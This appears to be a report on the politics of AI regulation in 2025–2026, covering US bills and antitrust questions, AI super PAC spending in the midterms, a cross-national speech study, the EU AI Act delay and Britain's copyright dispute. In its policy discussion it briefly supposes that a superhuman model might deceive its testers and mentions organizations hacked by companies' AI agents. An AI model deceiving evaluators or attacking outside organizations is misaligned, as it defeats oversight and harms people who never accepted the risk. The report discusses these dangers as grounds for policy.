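Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025, two years after they proposed a licensing body. The bill would put the testing program in the Department of Energy, which has long experience with nuclear weapons, and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing an advanced model without taking part. The department would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, but the bill sets no standard that a model must meet.

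The Bannon group goes further and wants "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release, the German Marshall Fund reported. Violators of Sanders and Casar's proposed ban would face up to 20 years in prison.

People disagree partly because they trust testing to different degrees. Government approval makes sense if officials can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Someone who thinks a superhuman system might deceive its testers, or cause harm before they finish, will prefer a ban to an approval process. But a ban requires a definition of superintelligence that a prosecutor could apply to a system nobody has built.

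People also trust different institutions. Bannon would give the decision to the executive branch, which he can comfortably do while Trump runs it. Sanders is unlikely to want Trump's officials deciding which companies may release a model. Conner would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, relied on the courts even more. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a judge that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one Commerce sent in June would not have met that test, although officials might still have used export law to get around the test. But a model's danger may become clear only after thousands of people have used it, and the government might not be able to prove an imminent catastrophe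 in time. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress and objected that evaluators would need no license. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

These groups also disagree about China. Sanders seeks a treaty with Beijing, while Amodei wrote on X that he would accept a pause if it was verifiable and "truly global," but thought one unlikely. He would rather slow China down with chip controls, so that democracies could regulate their own companies without falling behind.

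### The antitrust exemption

One company can easily follow Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily, but it may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The AI safety camp therefore wants developers to slow down together. Under American antitrust law, competitors who agree to delay their products risk a lawsuit, and citing safety may not protect them. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not overrule that choice by claiming competition was unsafe.

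Senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the 2026 defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The September warnings made the idea more important, because those asking for a slowdown now included the heads of the companies that would have to agree on one.

How much progressives have to fear from an antitrust exemption depends on what it covers. Since 2015, companies have been able to share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and extending that to new ways of attacking AI models would do little harm to competition. An exemption for agreements on release dates would be much riskier. A few dominant companies could hold back a cheaper product to keep prices high and describe the delay as caution, and customers paying those prices would have trouble telling whether the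 companies were being cautious or colluding. The companies could also write safety standards that only they could afford to meet. Antitrust progressives such as Lina Khan have warned about something close to this for years.

Congress could require officials to supervise any agreement. The Defense Production Act already allows this in other industries, where companies may cooperate on a national defense plan if the attorney general finds no less anticompetitive way to achieve its purpose. Supervision would protect customers better than the companies' promises. It would also give the executive branch another way to influence what developers release, the power that worried Conner and the Foundation for American Innovation after June.

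### The free-market objection

Free-market critics had predicted something like the June interventions. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute in Florida, warned in May that any point where the government can block a technology becomes a tool of political power, whoever builds it, and he preferred voluntary testing. A president who can delay a model for security reasons can also delay it because he dislikes its answers or its maker, and the developer may give in quietly to protect its next release.

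After the September warnings, venture capitalists close to Trump revived the charge from the 2023 licensing debate that the largest developers wanted to lock in favorable rules. Thomas Massie, a libertarian-leaning Republican from Kentucky who is leaving Congress, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and pay for politicians' campaigns. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote. Delay may also help foreign competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

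Supporters of a law reply that the arbitrary power already exists. Commerce withdrew two models without a published standard, a hearing or a new act of Congress, and a statute could require all three. They would also argue that voluntary testing does not protect those who never agreed to the risk, such as the organizations the companies' agents hacked.

This addresses the fear of arbitrary power fairly well, as long as the statute replaces the older powers instead of adding to them. It does less to prevent regulatory capture, because even if a law exempts small companies, frontier developers will still know more about their models than the officials who write the standards. Massie's complaint applies most directly to Anthropic's draft, since the company was proposing the terms on which the government could stop it.

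### Why no bill had passed

The House left for a six-week recess soon after the warnings and was not due back until after the election. In the Senate, disagreements over how far to go slowed talks on the bill most likely to pass (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Preemption of state laws made agreement even harder. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that by late September, the only measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the election was a weak one on electricity costs.

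Party leaders could not count on their members to vote together, because lawmakers' views were "all over the map" even within their own parties, as Touchberry (2026) put it in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*. Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent, but some wanted a pause and others wanted tests and reports. Republicans who favored regulation faced a possible presidential veto. The Accord probably made waiting easier, since they could point to the companies' promises.

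The pressure continued after the election. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent of Americans had said slowing AI development would be good. After the vote, Sanders declared AI a national emergency and again called for a pause. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a joint committee of both chambers, modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. Moran joined two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, to start a House caucus on AI safety. Whitesides rejected both doing nothing and banning AI, which puts his group at odds with both Trump and Sanders. As of early December, Congress had passed none of the proposals, and the June order's framework was still secret.

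## Money and votes in the 2026 midterm elections

Thomas Massie had complained that technology executives pay for the campaigns of the people who regulate them. In the 2026 elections they did, funding campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI policy.

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6, according to Transformer's tracker, which Gage cites. Groups that favor light regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. These figures cover only spending for or against candidates, not general advertising about AI. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, based on a different tracker. Spending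 reports due on December 3 may change both totals.

### Who paid, and for what

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The group wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It said it would support candidates of either party who were committed to a "national regulatory framework for AI," NOTUS reported.

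Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how such a group raises a huge sum, uses it to punish candidates who oppose the regulations its donors prefer, and gives money to allies in both parties. If the method works, lawmakers who have seen a colleague lose will avoid opposing the group, and it won't have to spend anything on them.

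Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It belongs to the AI safety camp and wants binding rules for frontier developers. Anthropic has given $40 million to its nonprofit, Public First Action, and Dario Amodei has given $1 million of his own to the network. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, according to Sledge. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because the nonprofit could use Anthropic's money to pay staff and lobbyists and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

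Two smaller groups represent what Gage calls AI Populists. Guardrails Alliance gets money from employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Tomorrow Together's leaders are Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Both groups spend mostly against candidates rather than for them. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic."

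Transformer's tracker lists both these populist groups and Public First as "pro-safety," but Public First wants Republicans to share responsibility for AI rules, while the populist groups want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. If the populists succeed, Public First will find it harder to recruit Republicans.

### One committee for each party

Leading the Future supports Democrats through a committee named Think Big and Republicans through one named American Mission. It gave each committee $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First also has a committee for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

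Both networks want a federal law, which will need votes from both parties in the Senate, and in 2025 neither could be sure which party would control Congress after the election. Separate committees also let each network write ads for each party's voters, and a Republican in a primary probably doesn't want voters to learn that the group buying his ads is helping elect Democrats elsewhere.

The arrangement did not keep donors of both parties happy. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and a member of Ron Conway's staff said that Conway, a major Democratic donor, regretted giving to the group. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Hashim argued that the group had repeated Fairshake's mistake of attracting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves. Leading the Future reported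 no new donations for the third quarter.

By late October, groups favorable to the AI industry had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

### The primary in New York

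The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, so the parties' national standing could not decide it. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Outside groups of all kinds spent over $40 million, more than in any other House primary that year. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

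Leading the Future had defeated Bores, who wrote a safety law, although Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him. But Lasher, who beat him, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Voters who preferred Lasher were not choosing lighter rules, and the industry did not gain an ally. The result may still have frightened other state legislators who were considering writing safety laws.

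Public First may have had more effect in North Carolina in March. It spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman who led her primary by just over 1,000 votes and faced a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The ads could easily have made the difference in a race that close, though so could many other things.

Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and the observers he interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. The groups may also have been saving for 2028, since Leading the Future had described its work as a "multi-cycle effort." Sam Altman said in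 October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Results in the contested races

The table covers the main contested races and one surprise, the defeat of a Democratic incumbent in Los Angeles. The vote shares come from Sataua and reflect the count on November 4. Most other details come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
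|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future for Darline Graham (R), $4.8 million | Graham lost, 46.7 to 51.1 percent |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R), $590,000; Guardrails Alliance against him | Flint lost, 45.7 to 51.5 percent |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), $509,000; Guardrails Alliance against her, $612,000 | Buckhout lost, 46.8 to 50.1 percent |
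| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (D), $260,000; Public First for Scott Singer (R), $857,000 | Moskowitz won, 51.5 to 46.4 percent |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R), $274,000 | Ricketts won, 50.3 to 43.7 percent |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First against Gabe Evans (R), $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First for Rhett Marques (R), $960,000 | Marques lost |
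| Ohio Senate | Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together against Jon Husted (R) | Husted lost |
| California 34th District | Guardrails Alliance against Jimmy Gomez (D) | Gomez lost |

These sums are approximate. For South Carolina, other counts put the industry's spending at $3.2 million or $4.1 million.

A group's overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that crypto super PACs spread small sums among candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards loyal lawmakers and raises the groups' win rates. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races they were favored to win, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also won mostly in safe seats.

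### The national swing

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and the Associated Press had counted at least seven Senate gains by the morning after the election, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Any group that opposed Republicans in close races was therefore likely to do well.

The populist groups reported the most impressive record. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's, so their supporters claim 11 wins in 11 attempts. Both groups opposed Husted, so the two lists contain only ten people, nine of them Republicans. Husted lost to the Democrat Sherrod Brown even though the crypto industry spent more than $64 million trying to defeat Brown. It is hard to credit a far smaller campaign about AI with Husted's defeat when that much spending could not prevent it.

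Gomez's race is the groups' best evidence that their advertising mattered. He was a Democratic incumbent, so a swing toward Democrats could not have hurt him. The race was still too close to call the next morning, so advertising might have made a difference. But this is only one race, and voters had other reasons to want a change.

Leading the Future's losses are just as hard to interpret. Gage writes that the network lost every competitive general election it entered, but that leaves out Moskowitz, whose race Sataua lists among the most competitive. The three candidates who lost were Republicans. Fox News described Flint's Montana district as reliably Republican when the network first backed him in April. Winning a primary in such a district is normally a cheap way to elect an ally, and the plan would probably have worked in most years.

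South Carolina is the most likely place for AI to have cost a candidate a Senate seat. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, ran ads calling her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline," and the industry's support for Graham made the nickname more damaging. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Iowa that night, so they could have won South Carolina without the data center issue. A proper test would compare the shift in votes there with the shift in similar states where data centers were not an issue.

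Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tried another approach, rating every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI "booster." It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans whose defeats it had counted were boosters, and concluded that lawmakers most in favor of AI were the most likely to lose. Supporting that conclusion also requires knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, because if most House Republicans are boosters, most of those who lose will be too.

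### Republicans who took safety money

The Democrats backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will represent San Francisco in the House. Manny Rutinel also won, beating Gabe Evans, the Republican behind the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. Four of the Republicans backed by the network lost: Singer in Florida, Marques in Alabama, and Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas.

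Gage names 13 candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First supported in notable races. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network had backed them. Party therefore predicts 12 of the 13 results, and knowing which network backed a candidate adds almost nothing to the prediction. Industry-backed Republicans also lost, which counts against the interpretation that voters don't reward Republicans for supporting safety rules.

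Ricketts is the exception, and he won against the national swing. Public First can't take much credit, because Nebraska normally elects Republicans comfortably and the network spent far less than Fairshake, which spent $13.5 million opposing his challenger, the independent Dan Osborn. Ricketts was already a sponsor of limits on chip sales to China, so his win keeps a Republican ally in office for both the national-security hawks and Public First.

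These results give Republicans no good reason to fear supporting safety rules. Leading the Future, the industry's main network, spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, Ted Lieu's Republican partner on the "kill switch" bill. By then, the network was willing to help a candidate who wanted more regulation than its founders did.

The losses still leave Public First with fewer Republican allies in Congress. The morning after the election, Hashim wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes they need for most bills. He expected those four votes to be easier to find because Republicans would be more willing to defy Trump and less afraid of the industry's money. But if Public First decides that money spent on Republicans is wasted, it will have less influence over the senators whose votes a safety law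 requires.

### A conservative group that promotes AI

The American Conservative placed Alliance for a Better Future near the skeptics of AI, while Gage placed it with the tech right. The group's campaign spending supports Gage's classification. In Kansas, it bought an ad for Senator Roger Marshall that promoted AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit." White calls the group a "conservative AI group."

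The American Conservative may have described the group's members correctly, since people can hold socially conservative views and also promote AI. But the group's choice of candidates looks more Republican than pro-industry. It spent $810,000 on Susan Collins of Maine, who had co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium on state AI laws. It also spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers in Michigan, who said in September that Amodei had persuaded him of the need to slow down. A group that chose candidates only for their support of light regulation would probably have backed neither. This one seems to have aimed mainly to keep the Senate Republican, using AI as one of its arguments. Marshall, Collins and Rogers all lost.

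### What voters told exit pollsters

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in choosing a candidate. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority called data centers a top issue. That overstates the result, because voters could evidently name several major factors, and all of the 56 percent could have cared more about another one. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that higher percentages cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

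The question also combined AI and data centers. Someone angry about electricity bills, someone afraid of superhuman machines and an electrician hoping for data center work could all have given the same answer and voted for different candidates.

Hart Research did ask about party in a separate exit poll and found that battleground voters preferred Democrats to Republicans on AI data centers by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The advocacy group Climate Power, which released the poll, had an interest in the result. Even if the figure is right, many of those voters may have preferred Democrats on most subjects that year.

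Hashim concluded that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Smith writes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. The local measures on data centers are better evidence of what voters wanted than the candidate races, because the measures were not tied to a candidate's party.

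## Party alignments on AI outside the United States

American arguments over AI take place inside two large parties. Most other democracies have more parties, and business conservatives and nationalists who distrust technology companies often belong to rival ones, but they usually say similar things about AI. The sharper disagreements abroad are between governments and members of their own political families.

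### What legislators in 33 countries said

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) examines how parties talk about AI's effect on work, using 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include the United States, Germany, Japan, Brazil, India and Kenya.

They first searched for words related to AI, automation and algorithms in each language, which produced 19,411 speeches. They kept the search broad to avoid missing relevant speeches, since they could discard irrelevant ones later. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, which was not given the speakers' parties, then picked out 5,317 speeches that connected AI to work, 3,076 of them directly. For each one, the model recorded whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted done. A speech could fall into more than one category.

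A human coder read 538 of the speeches and agreed with the model 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. A second coder, who read 190 speeches chosen largely because they were hard to classify, agreed 85.8 percent of the time.

| What speakers wanted | Share of mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2 percent | Support for companies adopting AI, infrastructure, national AI strategies |
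| Regulation and restriction | 21.8 percent | Limits on workplace surveillance, moratoriums, robot taxes |
| Training | 20.6 percent | Retraining, lifelong learning |
| Compensation | 2.3 percent | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income |

Earlier research on automation assumed that politicians would mostly debate compensation, since new technology usually creates losers who ask for help. Chueri and Törnberg expected compensation to be less prominent than regulation or investment, because AI's effects on jobs are still unsettled. They suggest that too few people have lost work to AI so far to form a constituency. Legislators are instead arguing about whether to speed up AI or restrain it.

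The radical left most clearly favored restraint. About nine in ten of its speeches that took a view described AI as a threat to workers, and the remedy it proposed most often was regulation. Greens also described AI as a threat more often than as an opportunity, but they called for regulation and investment about equally often. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities at similar rates and, on balance, favored investment. Liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats described AI as an opportunity in more than 80 percent of their speeches that took a view.

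The radical right, nationalist parties that campaign mainly against immigration, did the same. This is surprising because several studies have found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for these parties. Chueri and Törnberg think that national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries fit the radical right's usual message better than workplace regulation does.

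The American populist right seems to be an exception, with Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley attacking AI companies in terms that Bernie Sanders could use. But the study covers only lower houses, so it excludes speeches by Hawley, who is a senator, and Bannon, who holds no office. The American speeches it does cover were among the most optimistic in the study. Part of the contrast therefore comes from comparing a few prominent American dissenters with entire parliamentary parties elsewhere.

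The study also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favor investment, even after adjusting for party family, country and year. Opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. Ministers have to answer for economic growth and run public services that AI might make cheaper, while opposition members can concentrate on what might go wrong. The gap between government and opposition is smaller than the one between left and right, and it does not prove that taking office changes a party's position.

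These results describe what parties say in speeches, and they may vote or legislate differently. The results also leave out debates about chips, dangerous models and data centers unless the speaker mentioned work. Even in 2026, speeches on AI and work made up well under 1 percent of the total. Large job losses could still change the pattern and give the radical right a reason to turn against AI.

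### Three governments against rules for foundation models

European Union laws need the agreement of both the European Parliament, whose members sit in party groups, and the Council, which represents national governments. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, originally regulated AI by how it is used, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. In June 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, the Parliament added duties for companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build applications on.

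On November 18, 2023, with negotiations near their end, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing such rules. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of bias studies. They would face sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

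The three governments had little in common politically. Emmanuel Macron's centrists governed France, a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals governed Germany, and Giorgia Meloni's nationalists led Italy's government. The Parliament's two lead negotiators, who wanted binding rules, came from the same political families as some of the governing parties. Brando Benifei was an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache was a Romanian member of the liberal group that included Macron's party.

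France and Germany each had a company to protect. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, compared a foundation model to an engine or a programming language. In a post quoted by Willison, he wrote that nobody regulates the C language just because criminals can write malware in it, so lawmakers should regulate uses of models. Andrew Ng made much the same argument against SB 1047 the following year. The comparison is weak because a small company building on someone else's model often cannot inspect it or correct its faults. A law that regulates only uses may hold that company responsible for problems that only the developer can fix.

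Mistral was a few months old and had 22 employees, but it was well connected. Cédric O, Macron's former minister for digital affairs, was an adviser and major shareholder from the start, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025). As a minister in 2022, he had said, "we need more regulation," but he later helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha, a German developer, and senior German politicians from June to November 2023.

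The campaigners concluded that these companies had "captured" the process. They have good evidence that the companies had access, but the governments got only part of what they wanted. After 36 hours of talks in December, negotiators kept binding rules for foundation models. Most developers would face only transparency duties. Stricter duties would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that probably only GPT-4 had passed at the time. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us."

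In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which was investing €15 million. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied on the act. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules, so the overlap does not prove that it was a front. But the overlap weakened the argument that lighter rules would keep European AI independent of American companies.

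### Delaying the AI Act

The Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. Twenty months later, the Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and European leaders had become more worried about competitiveness.

The Parliament adopted its opening position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The three groups to the right of the center-right European People's Party (EPP) held well over 150 seats, so most of their members who voted must have supported it. Industrial AI was harder to agree on. The EPP and Friedrich Merz, Germany's conservative chancellor since 2025, wanted to exempt most AI in products such as medical devices and machines. heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* reported that supporters of an exemption saw the AI Act as duplicate regulation,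 because manufacturers like Siemens and Bosch already have to follow safety laws for each type of product. Greens, Social Democrats and several national governments resisted the exemption.

The talks collapsed in late April 2026. The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) noted that Merz had also diverged from his coalition partner, the Social Democrats. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* reports that Germany then won over France and Italy, but the deal reached on May 7 exempted only machinery, one of 12 product sectors. The same three countries had worked together in 2023, when a Social Democrat led Germany, so Berlin's efforts to protect German companies from the AI Act continued despite a change of chancellor.

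According to Reed Smith's *Sweet and sour changes to the EU AI Act almost finalized*, most rules for high-risk AI, due to apply in August 2026, would be delayed until December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into products until August 2, 2028. The deal also banned the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent, after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The rules for foundation models that governments had fought over in 2023 stayed in force.

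The Parliament approved the deal on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The table compares that vote with the 2024 vote, using roll calls from HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Each entry gives votes for, against and abstentions.

| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | Delay and changes, June 2026 |
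|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (center-right) | 153–1–4 | 167–0–1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129–0–1 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew (liberal) | 80–2–7 | 57–0–11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58–6–0 | 35–2–9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38–8–13 | 13–0–62 |
| Identity and Democracy (2024); Patriots for Europe (2026) | 41–1–11 | 20–6–51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Did not exist | 0–0–22 |
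| The Left | 4–21–4 | 8–31–2 |
| No group | 20–7–9 | 9–14–5 |

The groups on the far right mostly abstained because they wanted more deregulation. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists, said the changes did too little to simplify the law and support AI development. The Patriots tried to have the deal rejected and lost by 468 votes to 135. This fits what Chueri and Törnberg found in speeches, although most of the radical right had voted for the AI Act itself in 2024.

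The Greens complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the law, then mostly voted for the deal. The new ban on sexual images probably made it easier for them to vote yes, since rejecting the delay would have meant rejecting the ban too. The Left made the same complaint and voted no. It had also opposed the original AI Act, which many of its members considered too weak.

Nationality sometimes mattered more than party. Only seven of the 73 French members who voted supported the 2026 deal, compared with 65 of 73 for the AI Act two years earlier. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that French liberals and Socialists largely abstained, breaking with their groups. Abstaining put French parties that seldom agree, including the National Rally (part of the Patriots group), on the same side without committing them to a common alternative.

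The EPP could have tried to pass a more deregulatory text with the far right. Together with the three groups to its right, it accounted for 342 of the 654 votes cast in June, a majority. It won a November 2026 vote on faster environmental assessments with those groups, while Socialists and Greens were opposed, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*. But the final AI text also had to satisfy national governments, which had refused in April to weaken the rules on industrial AI. The EPP settled for a smaller change that the Socialists and liberals would accept. Together, the EPP, Socialists and liberals supplied 338 of the 423 votes in favor.

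This governing coalition had a narrow purpose. Its members endorsed a text and enacted it, and the Council gave its formal approval on June 29. But they agreed more on postponing the high-risk rules than on what those rules should ultimately require. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought Brussels had mainly gained time. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that industry considered the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far.

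### Artists and peers against a Labour government

When legislators in the 33 parliaments called for regulation, they most often wanted protection for copyright, creative work and the media, at 36.1 percent. Safeguards against job losses made up 27.2 percent, and rules on software that manages workers made up 13 percent. The most dramatic copyright fight was in Britain.

Keir Starmer's Labour government took office in 2024 seeking economic growth and saw AI as a source of it. That December it proposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Ministers argued that unclear law was holding back both technology companies and the creative industries, and that without the change developers would train their models in countries with looser rules. Artists replied that they could not keep track of every company copying their work, and that companies should have to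 ask permission.

Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as an independent, proposed amendments to a broader data bill. The main one would have made AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Without that information, an author has little chance of proving infringement or negotiating a fee. Conservative, Liberal Democrat and independent peers voted with her, along with a few from Labour. Elton John, who had endorsed Labour at the election, joined Paul McCartney, Dua Lipa and hundreds of others in supporting her.

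The Lords defeated the government five times between January and June 2025, once by 289 votes to 118. Each time, the House of Commons, where Labour had a large majority, removed the Lords' changes. Ministers said they would not settle one part of copyright policy before they had finished considering the rest. The unelected Lords can delay a bill but by convention let the Commons have the final word, and they gave way in June.

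Kidron's supporters had more in common with one another than the American senators who struck down the moratorium on state AI laws did. They repeatedly voted for a text that would have created a new duty for companies, rather than only opposing the same measure. They lacked the votes in the Commons to become a governing coalition.

The Conservatives' change of position on copyright supports the finding about governing parties. In 2022 a Conservative government proposed an even broader copyright exception, with no right to opt out, but dropped it the next year after creative industries protested. In opposition, Conservative peers voted to restrict AI companies. Losing power was probably not the only reason for the change, because generative AI had since made the threat to artists much more obvious.

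The peers lost on disclosure, but the government accepted duties in the final act to assess the economic effects of its options and to report on the use of copyrighted works in AI. In December 2025 it reported that only 3 percent of online respondents to its consultation had supported its preferred plan, the opt-out that had provoked the fight, while 88 percent wanted companies to obtain licenses in every case. People with work to protect had the strongest reason to reply, so these figures are a poor measure of wider public opinion. In March 2026 ministers said that they no longer had a preferred option, which set the opt-out plan aside at least for the time being.

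British law may still do little for artists when companies copy their work abroad. In November 2025 the High Court rejected most of Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. Getty had already dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

### The pope's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV has influence in both Europe and the United States without belonging to any party. Two days after his election in May 2025, he said he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum novarum* defended workers during the Industrial Revolution. He called AI another industrial revolution that challenged human dignity, justice and labor. He addressed those concerns more formally in his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, a letter on church teaching.

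The Catholic Church supports unions and fair wages but is conservative on marriage and abortion. A union leader and a religious conservative can therefore both cite the pope on AI, although they would disagree about much else he teaches. Either can share his concern for human dignity without supporting a particular law.

Europe's Christian democratic parties would be a good test of the encyclical's influence, because many of them grew out of this teaching. They have been among the most enthusiastic supporters of AI in parliament, and the EPP, the group most of them belong to, led the effort to exempt industrial AI from the AI Act. The speeches Chueri and Törnberg analyzed end in April 2026, too early to show whether the pope has changed how these parties talk about AI and work.

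## What explains the alliances

People in Washington, Sacramento, Brussels and London have broken with their usual allies over AI. Some wrote and passed a measure with new allies, while others joined forces only to block someone else's.

| Case | Who left their usual side | What they objected to | Did they share a program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, 2023–2024 | JD Vance, who agreed with Lina Khan | Control of AI by a few companies | No |
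| SB 1047, 2024 | Elon Musk for it; Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna against it | Supporters: release of dangerous models. Opponents: premature rules | Supporters had the bill; opponents had no common alternative |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, 17 Republican governors | Loss of state power over AI | No |
| British copyright fight, 2025 | A few Labour peers | Copying of creative work without permission | Yes, a duty to disclose |
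| Chip sales to China, 2025–2026 | Jim Banks, Brian Mast and other Republicans | Trump's willingness to sell | Yes, limits on sales and review by Congress |
| Data centers, 2026 | Republican voters against Trump; building trades unions against progressives | Voters: local costs. Unions: lost work | Local bans, but no national plan |
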